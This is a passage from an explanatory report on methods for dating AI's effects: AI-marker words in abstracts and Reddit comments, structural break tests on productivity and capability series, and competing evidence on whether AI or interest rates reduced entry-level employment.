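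Lee's estimates of AI use also show how much the method matters. Lee picked words from half of the journals and measured their use in the other half, to avoid choosing words that had risen by chance. The simple gap then gave 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. The method of Holzwarth and colleagues, with the same precaution, gave 41.9% and 72.1%, so AI use passed 50% in 2026 by that method but not by the simple gap.

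Part of the change could come from new research topics rather than AI. Lee had three language models sort the chosen words into style and subject matter. When Lee counted only the words that all three classified as style, the 2026 gap fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points. But comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar earlier abstract in the same journal left a gap of 34.1 points, so a change of topic probably does not explain most of the gap.

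### Reddit comments

AI-written text seems to have appeared much sooner on the discussion site Reddit. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied about 9 million long comments posted in 51 communities between 2022 and 2024. They used a detector that measures how closely a text fits the statistical patterns of a language model, and counted only comments that it rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written.

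La Cava and colleagues date the first measurable increase in machine-generated text to November 2022 and link it to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was available only on the last day of that month. Some of the early detections may be errors. In a community for teenagers, the detector flagged comments from before ChatGPT that were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues think older text generators wrote them, but the detector could also have misclassified repetitive human writing.

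The wave that followed in the first half of 2023 is more convincing because it reached nearly all the communities. The share of flagged comments peaked at 8.5% among the teenagers in February 2023 and at 6.3% in a community for science questions that July. It then became fairly stable overall. These estimates are deliberately low, and relaxing the threshold from 99% to 95% roughly doubles them.

| Writing | Evidence | First clear rise |
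|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Detector | Around the start of 2023 |
| Biomedical journal papers | Marker words | Early 2023 |
| English abstracts of Korean articles | Marker words | 2023 |
| Medical preprints | Em dashes | Around the start of 2024 |
| Korean abstracts | Marker words | Late 2024 |

This order probably reflects some real differences in when each group adopted AI. A Reddit user can paste in a chatbot's answer in seconds at little risk, while a researcher has a reputation to protect. But the evidence differs from row to row, so the gaps between the dates do not reliably measure how much faster one group adopted AI than another.

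### Words that fall out of use

The words associated with AI-written text change over time. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) tracked 80 suspected AI words and phrases through 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Thirty of the terms became less common in 2025.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
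| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell by more than half, but the other words make it very unlikely that AI use did the same, so tracking "delve" alone would mislead an analyst. Authors may have started deleting the word once it became notorious, and other research cited by Holzwarth and colleagues has found this kind of avoidance.

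Newer models also use different words. Lee asked several models to write Korean abstracts. One from 2024 used a verb meaning "contribute" in 77% of its abstracts, while two from 2026 used it and similar favourites in only 1 to 6%. In real Korean abstracts, the same verb fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while "suggest" rose from 13.0% to 21.4%.

A fixed word list therefore works best for the period when researchers compiled it. Holzwarth and colleagues used a list based on words that had become more common by 2024, so they may have missed words that only the 2023 models used unusually often, and underestimated AI use that year. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) have a similar problem in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* They tracked 12 words, but added five of them only after checking that their use had climbed sharply in 2024, so a large rise in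 those five words that year is partly a result of how they chose them.

People can also pick up AI vocabulary without using AI. Researchers have found words typical of ChatGPT becoming more common in podcasts and academic talks, where speakers are presumably not reading from a chatbot. Lee tested whether imitation could explain the Korean results by checking how often old and new words appeared together. Authors who had only picked up a few fashionable words should still use their old ones alongside them. But a plain verb meaning "take a look at" appeared in only 7.3% of the 2026 abstracts that contained a rising word, compared with 12.7% of those that didn't. This suggests that style changed across whole abstracts, which fits AI editing better than the spread of single words. Authors who have learned to write like a chatbot throughout could still produce the same pattern.

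All of this makes the counterfactual less reliable every year. Holzwarth and colleagues used five years of data to predict what people would have written three years later without AI. They expected about 84% of papers in 2025 to contain at least one of their 251 words, and found that 95% did. If human writing had changed enough to raise the expected share to 90%, the estimate of AI use would drop from 68% to 50%. Lee's tests on years before ChatGPT found errors of up to 2.9 percentage points for sets of Korean words, and an error of that size here would still leave the estimate at about 60%. But those tests cannot measure how much people have since imitated AI writing, because there was little of it to imitate before ChatGPT.

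### What archives keep

Traces are useful only if the archive preserves them. Czuma first looked for em dashes in PubMed, the main database of medical abstracts, and found none because PubMed converts typographic punctuation to simpler characters. Czuma's separate audit found that the original marks survive in only about 0.6% of its abstracts. A historian using only PubMed would conclude that medical authors never adopted the em dash. The web pages on medRxiv simplify punctuation too, and Czuma could do the study only because the site also offers files that keep the original characters. Marker words are safer to use because an archive can change punctuation without changing the wording.

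The choice of database can also change the estimated date. Kousha and Thelwall searched for their 12 words in six databases. In five, use grew slightly in 2023 and much more in 2024, but in OpenAlex the growth came in 2023. They suspect that OpenAlex dates a paper by the earliest version it can find, often a preprint, while the others use the date of formal publication. The same paper can therefore be dated to 2023 in one database and 2024 in another.

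A change in layout can look like a change in writing. When Lee first ran the analysis on a year before ChatGPT, a phrase meaning "conclusion and suggestions" was 33 times as common as expected, because some journals had begun to require labelled sections in their abstracts and the phrase was one of the labels. Lee removed the labels from every year before looking for AI, but could easily have missed them without testing a year when there was no AI to find.

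## Dating by a break in a statistical series

Most of what AI might change in an industry, such as output, prices and employment, is measured in numbers, so there is no text to search. Analysts can instead look for a break, which is a date at which the level or slope of a statistical series changes. This requires a long record of whatever AI may have affected, but analysts can do it without knowing who used AI. The methods work much better for sudden changes than for gradual ones, and some produce a date even for a series that has no break.

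### Jumps and changes of slope

Suppose output per hour in an industry starts at 100 and normally rises by 2 points a year. If it jumps, it might rise by 10 points in one year and then go back to rising by 2. If its slope changes, it might rise by 4 points every year from then on. After four years, output per hour is 8 points above its old path in both cases. An analyst would probably notice the jump within a year. The change of slope adds only 2 points in its first year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

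Software security may have changed abruptly in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find such flaws by itself. Disclosures may fall again once the organisations have worked through a backlog, so one month of data cannot show whether the increase is permanent.

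Slow adoption can make a one-time jump in productivity look like a change in its growth rate. If a technology makes each firm 10% more productive but spreads evenly across firms over ten years, the industry's productivity grows about 1 percentage point a year faster for a decade and then returns to its old growth rate. During that decade, analysts cannot tell from the productivity figures alone whether the faster growth will last.

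### The size of a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how this research group compares jumps in very different technologies. It converts each one into the number of years of earlier progress that it equals:

size of jump = (new value − last value)/(past progress per year) − years since the last value

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stagnates for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once has a jump of zero.

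AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in 38 historical trends by how many years of progress each jump was worth. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, although the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean, a jump large enough to date without a statistical test.

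The examples from AI are much smaller. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many people credit with starting the current period of AI research, did not raise accuracy by more than ten years' worth of progress, though there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to a 2007 rise in chess programs' ratings worth a bit over five years of progress.

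The size of a jump depends on what the analyst thinks would have happened otherwise. AI Impacts fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which steepens even faster, to the same records of Royal Navy ships. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential curve but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

The measure also reveals little about slope, which often matters more in the long run. Soon after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI Impacts usually waits for two unusually large steps in a row before it treats faster progress as a new trend, so it can recognise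 a change of slope only some time after the change begins.

### Testing a date and searching for one

If an analyst already has a date in mind, the usual method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then separate models to the years before and after the date. The two models always fit at least as well as the single one, because each period gets its own coefficients. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

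The simplest version compares averages. Let S1 be the sum of squared errors around a single average, S2 the sum around two separate averages, and n the number of observations. The test statistic is

F = (S1 − S2)/(S2/(n − 2))

The table gives ten years of productivity growth for two invented industries. A change in average growth is a change in the slope of productivity. The last two columns show S2 for each year in which a new average could begin, leaving at least two years on either side of the break.

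| Year | Growth in A (%) | Growth in B (%) | S2 for A | S2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | | |

Suppose an AI tool reached industry A at the start of year 6. Growth averaged 1.4% before then and 3.4% after. The squared errors add up to 2.4 around these two averages and 12.4 around the overall average of 2.4%, so F is 10/(2.4/8), or 33. With ten observations and a date chosen in advance, F would exceed 5.3 by chance only one time in twenty, so 33 is strong evidence of a change.

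An analyst without a date in mind can run the test for every possible year and pick the year that gives the smallest error, a method Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. The best of many dates will often appear to mark a break by chance, so the usual thresholds are too low. Donald Andrews calculated suitable thresholds in 1993. For a change in the average of a long series, the threshold rises from about 3.8 for a date fixed in advance to about 8.7 for a search over the middle 70% of dates. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for a break of unknown date among three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

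A series may also break more than once, and in 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for dating several breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total error. Adding a break never increases the error, and nine breaks would fit ten observations perfectly, so the method also tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would.

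### Why gradual changes have vague dates

For industry A, the search picks year 6, and only year 7 fits nearly as well. Industry B's growth has the same ten-year average but drifts upwards unevenly. For B, the search picks year 4, although nothing in particular happened that year. The F statistic for that break is 11, which is above Andrews's threshold, but the threshold is only a rough guide for a series this short.

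One standard method for putting an interval around the break date keeps every date whose error is close enough to the smallest, allowing a larger gap when the series is noisier. At the 95% level, it keeps years 6 and 7 for industry A. For industry B, it keeps every year from 3 to 8, which is all but one of the years searched. An analyst who reported only "year 4" for industry B would hide how uncertain that date is.

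A second check is to fit a straight line to the growth rates, which assumes a steady rise and needs no date. For B, the line leaves an error of 4.0, almost as small as the 3.5 from the best break. For A, it leaves 4.8, twice the error of the break. For series that never settle between changes, *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) covers models whose parameters can change in every period. These models estimate how growth changed from year to year, but the analyst must still decide which year, if any, to call the start.

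### Searches that have to return a date

A search for the best place to split a series will always find one, even in random numbers. The method therefore needs a way to conclude that there was no break. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*. They sorted about 253,000 Reddit posts and comments on AI, written in 26 education communities between November 2022 and April 2026, into 17 themes such as cheating and career worries. Then they looked for months when the mix of themes changed.

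One algorithm the researchers used, PELT, determines the number of breaks itself and adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. PELT found no breaks at any penalty they tried. Two other algorithms, which require the number of breaks to be set in advance, gave the same dates as each other.

| Breaks requested | Dates returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | July 2024 |
| 2 | September 2023, July 2024 |
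| 3 | September 2023, July 2024, December 2024 |
| 4 | April 2023, September 2023, July 2024, December 2024 |
| 5 | April 2023, September 2023, February 2024, July 2024, December 2024 |

Yüce and colleagues adopted the two-break version and named the three periods a detection crisis, an enforcement surge and a practical turn. They accept that PELT's result means the discussion drifted over many months. The periods are a reasonable way to describe that drift. For example, posts about punishing misconduct rose from 8.8% of the total in the first period to 12.5% in the second.

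The dates themselves deserve less weight. An analysis forced to find one break in a steady drift will place it in the middle, and July 2024 is the 21st of the 42 months. If forced to find two, it will place them a third and two-thirds of the way through, around January 2024 and March 2025. The two dates found were earlier, which suggests that the discussion changed faster at first. The school calendar may also have influenced them, since the second period runs from September to June, which is one school year.

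Analysts can also guard against false breaks by testing placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tested every month of 2022 as a possible break in the relationship between AI patent publications and Google searches about AI. Four months contained what they considered milestones: the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 in April and Stable Diffusion in August, a White House statement of AI rights in October, and the release of ChatGPT in November. The other eight were placebos.

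For each of twelve months, Rafe and Das compared a single model of the two years around it with separate models of the year before and the year after. A positive score meant that the separate models did better. In ten of the twelve months, they did worse. February, a placebo month, ranked first with 0.358, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th with −3.711. The paper says that no milestone reached the top three, but its table puts DALL-E 2 second with 0.130. Without the placebos, an analyst might have taken that score as a sign that DALL-E 2 changed something.

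This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most inventions prompted by ChatGPT would appear after December 2023, when the data end. Rafe and Das also report that the estimated relationship between patents and searches changed most around ChatGPT's launch, although that measure did not enter the score. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ten years of monthly data give it limited power to detect a break.

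### Dating the computer's effect on productivity

The most important use of these methods is to date changes in productivity, because economists have decades of records and can compare AI with an earlier technology. Hansen searched for breaks in output per hour at American factories making durable goods, such as cars, machinery and computers. His monthly data, described in Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, run from March 1947 to April 2001. He found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of others in the 1960s and early 1980s.

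Even with 650 monthly observations, the range for the date of the computer-era break is about four years wide. Hansen also wrote at least five years after the break. Because durable goods include computers, some of the acceleration may reflect how quickly computer makers improved their own products rather than how other industries used computers.

### The claim of a pickup in 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI had begun to raise American productivity. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the previous decade, and thought the economy might be reaching the rising part of the J-curve. The Economist estimated lower growth for the year. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found limited evidence so far of a significant AI effect in national productivity figures.

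Measured productivity depends on output and hours worked, and some of the data behind the claim were still changing. The government had just reduced its estimate of job growth during 2025 by about 400,000, or a quarter of 1% of all jobs, which raised estimated productivity at the end of the year by roughly the same percentage. But Brynjolfsson also relied on a forecast of 3.7% annualized economic growth in the final quarter, and the first official estimate, later that month, was 1.4%.

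The 2.3-point difference is an annual rate, so it lowers output in that quarter by about 0.6%. This is more than twice the effect of the jobs revision, and in the opposite direction. It would take about 0.6 points off productivity growth measured from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about 0.15 points off growth in the annual average. Economists can therefore disagree about 2025 partly because they measure the year's growth differently.

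Revisions to statistics can also change a technology's measured effect years later. In 1999 the US government began counting business spending on software as investment, which raised measured growth for the 1990s. Before then, economists looking for the computer's effect used statistics that left out part of what firms produced and bought.

Carollo and colleagues date most of the recent rise to before generative AI. The official figures fit this dating better than a break in 2025, because growth over the latest year was no higher than the average since the end of 2019. The researchers still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, though they acknowledge considerable uncertainty about the size and timing of those effects.

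A formal search would not settle the matter yet. Analysts usually leave out the first and last 15% of dates because a model can fit a few observations almost perfectly by luck. The official quarterly series begins in 1947, so a standard search of the whole series cannot place a break after late 2014. Starting the data in 2007 moves that limit only to late 2023. An analyst can use a narrower margin or test 2025 as a known date, but few observations follow the break either way. Pandemic swings in productivity also complicate the test. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) distinguishes breaks in a series' average from breaks in its variance, and the basic Chow test can confuse the two because it assumes equally large fluctuations on both sides of the date.

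### How long a rise takes to show

A rough calculation shows why economists have to wait. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and the fluctuations in different years are unrelated. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.3/√n. If true growth rises by 1 point, the rise equals two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a change seriously, when

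1 = 2 × 1.3/√n, so n = (2.6)² = 6.8 years

By this calculation, the rise takes about seven years to show, which is optimistic for two reasons. The observed rise will be smaller than the true one about half the time, so after seven years an economist has only an even chance of having enough evidence. The calculation also treats the old average as known exactly, but economists have to estimate it from years that fluctuated too.

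| Situation | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Rise of 1 point, old average known | 7 |
| Same, with a four-in-five chance of detection | 14 |
| Rise of 1 point, old average estimated from 12 years | 15 to 16 |
| Rise of 0.7 points, old average known | 14 |

Using quarterly data would not shorten the wait much. There are four times as many observations, but each quarter's growth rate fluctuates more.

The actual increase was 0.7 points, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% over the nearly seven years since. By this calculation, that is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance alone could explain it. Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7% for 2025 is about 1.3 points, or one standard deviation, above the average for the previous decade. Growth would be that far above average in about one year in six even if nothing had changed. If it stayed at 2.7%, however, the increase would reach two standard errors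 after four years, so the evidence could become fairly strong by the end of 2028.

### The 2024 break in AI capabilities

A series with less noise can reveal a change of slope much sooner. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines AI models' results on dozens of tests, called benchmarks, into one score for each model. It needs to combine them because models soon get nearly everything right on an easy test, after which that test can no longer show progress. The index estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. In its basic form, a model with capability C should score

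1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

on a test with difficulty D, where a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Epoch's method as a piecewise-linear regression, which fits a straight line on each side of a date and selects the date that gives the best fit. They treat the result as support for their theory that AI advances through long periods of stasis and sudden leaps. But the result shows neither stasis nor a leap, because the score was already rising before April 2024 and only rose faster afterwards.

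In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI then tested whether progress had sped up at all. Its researchers fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results they had held back. This is a harder test than fitting known data, because a more flexible curve does not automatically do better. On three of the four measures, they found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two independent straight lines predicted best across those three.

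The month of the break is less certain than the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the training methods behind them. But OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, five months after the break. A later Epoch AI analysis dates the faster trend from that September instead, with reasoning models improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

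A small jump could explain the gap between April and September. Suppose the best score followed the old line until September, jumped by 3 points with the first reasoning models, and then rose by 15 points a year. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the steeper one must start early enough to be 3 points above the old line by September. It gains 7 points a year on the old line, so it would start 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. The em dash model had the opposite problem, because its fixed date came a year before the rise began.

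The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133.0 to 138.0, a range equal to about four months of progress at the later pace. Estimates from before 2023 are even less certain, and Epoch advises using them with caution. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

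A more basic objection is that the spacing of the points on the index depends on assumptions in the model. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Stretching the lower part of the scale, so that 8 of the old points counted as 15, would turn the two lines into one straight line and remove the break.

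Measuring progress in units of time avoids this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure also accelerated in 2024, but by 40% rather than 90%, and Epoch AI places the break in October. An analyst using METR's series could easily credit reasoning models for the acceleration, while one who accepted the April date would need to find an earlier cause.

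## Separating AI from trends that overlap it

A break shows when a series changed, but not why. Suppose an index of job postings stands at 100 in March 2022. Higher interest rates cut it by 1 point a month from April 2022, and AI cuts it by another point a month from January 2024. By December 2024 the index is down to 55. An analyst who blames the whole fall on AI will date AI's effect to April 2022, 21 months too early, and estimate it at 45 points instead of 12.

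Starting the comparison at ChatGPT's release doesn't solve the problem. The index stands at 92 in November 2022 and falls 37 points over the next 25 months, but interest rates account for 25 of those points. An analyst who attributed the whole fall to AI would date the start of its effect 13 months too early. The overlap can also hide AI's arrival. If interest rates stopped reducing job postings in January 2024, just as AI began to, the index would keep falling by 1 point a month, and a search for breaks in the trend would find none at that date.

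Economists disagree about how much AI, rather than other trends, has affected entry-level jobs in the United States. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom, and many offices had recently moved to remote work. Any of these could have reduced the hiring of young office workers even without AI.

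### Difference-in-differences and event studies

To remove an overlapping trend, economists look for a comparison group that felt the trend but not the technology. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in that group from the change in the exposed one:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The table adds two possible comparison groups to the example, neither of which AI affects. Interest rates cut postings by 1 point a month in one group, the same as in the exposed occupations, and by half a point a month in the other.

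| Month | Exposed occupations | Comparison group, equally sensitive to rates | Comparison group, half as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 2022 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
| December 2023 | 79 | 79 | 89.5 |
| December 2024 | 55 | 67 | 83.5 |

Between November 2022 and December 2024, the exposed occupations lose 37 points. Subtracting the equally sensitive group's loss of 25 gives the true effect, 12. Subtracting the less sensitive group's loss of 12.5 gives 24.5, about twice the true effect. The method works only if the exposed and comparison groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which nobody can observe.

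An event study offers a partial check, because it estimates the gap between the groups in every month, relative to a base month, instead of comparing one "before" with one "after". With the equally sensitive group, the gap stays at zero until December 2023 and then opens, which gives the right date. With the less sensitive group, the exposed occupations are already losing half a point a month well before ChatGPT's release. Economists call this a pre-trend, and they treat it as a sign that something other than the event was already driving the groups apart.

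### The payroll regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran an event study on records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes only full-time workers. A smaller sample goes back to January 2018. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Eloundou's team judged whether a language model could cut the time each task in a job takes by at least half. The scores run from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

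For each age group, the economists estimated

log E(y_fqt) = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here y_fqt is the number of workers in that age group at firm f, in exposure fifth q, in month t, and E(y_fqt) is its expected value. The term α_fq accounts for each firm's usual number of workers in each fifth, and β_ft accounts for anything that changes employment in every fifth of the firm by the same percentage in a given month. The term γ_qt is the remaining gap between fifth q and the least exposed fifth, measured from November 2022.

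Suppose a firm has 20 young workers in its most exposed jobs and 20 in its least exposed jobs in November 2022. If a hiring freeze reduces both groups to 16, β accounts for the whole change and γ is zero. If the groups instead fall to 14 and 16, γ is ln(14/20) − ln(16/20), or −0.13, meaning that exposed employment is 12.5% lower than if it had fallen at the same rate as the least exposed employment. A freeze that shrinks both groups by the same proportion doesn't affect γ, whether it was caused by interest rates or a bad product launch. But a force that affects some jobs in the firm more than others, such as remote work, can still affect γ.

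By June 2026, γ for workers aged 22 to 25 was −0.068 in the most exposed fifth and −0.113 in the second most exposed, or declines of about 7% and 11%. Estimates for older workers were generally much smaller or indistinguishable from zero. The declines for young workers are smaller than the economists' headline figure of 19%, which compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three without a regression.

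These within-firm estimates are also sensitive to how the data are prepared. In August 2025 the economists reported −0.117 for the most exposed fifth. They have since improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and used workers' own histories to fill in missing occupations, since about 30% of records lacked a job title. Under the original sample rules, the estimate from the new data is −0.053 and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth did not weaken, moving from −0.105 to −0.128.

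### Weaknesses in the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested rival explanations by comparing whole occupations, though they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

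| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work postings and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

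Controlling for education cuts the gap in half, and no other single control makes a large difference. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to use as a comparison.

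The pre-trend is a more serious problem for dating the change. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the early pandemic, peaking around mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it would have stopped around November 2022, when the gain was gone, but the exposed occupations then lost another 17 points.

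This is a good argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but it does not show that anything new began in November 2022. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 in the 43 months after it, or about 5 points a year in both periods. Two causes could have followed each other closely enough to keep the pace steady, as in the invented series, but the average pace alone gives no reason to place a break at the release.

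The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows young workers in the most exposed fifth falling behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 points. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap is 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Their results differ most for education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points and the survey shows the exposed occupations ahead by 25. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

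### The case for interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They analysed more than 238 million American job postings and found that postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in forty years. These postings then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

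They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so soon after ChatGPT's release. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had already happened. OpenAI had only started letting businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software that March, and it did not offer a company version with security assurances until August. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but anyone with the postings data can check their dates.

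Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a decision to stop employing beginners. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. The two also found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that junior postings stabilised sooner.

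In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using Gregor Zens and colleagues' estimates of how strongly interest rates affect each occupation, they found that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs did worse whether or not their occupations were rate-sensitive.

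Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Both sides can be right, since the tasks that older machines and software could automate are not necessarily those a language model can do. But the estimates are weak evidence for either argument because they come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from old ones.

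In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the decline for the most exposed young workers became noticeable in the within-firm regression only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. However, the 2024 date comes from the version of the data they used before the August revision. With that version, they estimated a within-firm decline of about 16% by October 2025, compared with the 7% they now report for June 2026.

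Their August revision also addresses the point about age groups. Exposed jobs do depend more on new graduates, so a general hiring freeze could hurt them more. But the same gap appears in occupations that mostly don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where less exposed jobs don't have the advantage of relying less on new graduates. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. This is evidence against interest rates being the only cause, though they could have started the decline.

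### Unemployment claims and new graduates

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar date using different records. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. This chance is normally 20 to 80% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

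They also searched for breaks with the Bai–Perron method and found one in April 2022. The least exposed fifth of occupations has a break in that month too, so this result alone does not show that anything happened specifically to AI-exposed work. For the two most exposed fifths, the search found breaks in April of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. These are 12 months apart, the minimum the researchers allowed, which left little room for the 2022 break to fall earlier. The shrinking advantage is better evidence for an early start.

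Frank and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of interest rates. In one regression, they let the effect of AI exposure change after ChatGPT's release but not with the interest rate. Unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation appeared to rise by about 80% after the release, relative to an unexposed one. When they also let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the estimated ChatGPT effect became slightly negative and was no longer statistically significant. In a simpler model without a ChatGPT effect, the estimated risk in a fully exposed occupation was 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the interest rate was zero, but only 19% lower when it was 5%.

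This shows how easily a study can mistake either cause for the other. The interest rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release and stayed high long afterwards, so a model's term for high rates covers almost the same months as a term for the ChatGPT period. The rate term could therefore absorb a real effect of AI, just as a ChatGPT term can absorb an effect of rates. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they can barely distinguish the two in their data, and regard this as a reason not to use ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment.

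Claims data also leave out most people looking for their first job, because people who have never worked usually can't claim. To study them, the researchers used LinkedIn profiles and found that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, and that the shortfall began before ChatGPT. For the class of 2021, it appeared in the first few months after graduation, in mid-2021, before the Federal Reserve had raised rates, so interest rates cannot be the whole explanation either. The shortfall also appeared in well-paid jobs generally, not just those exposed to AI.

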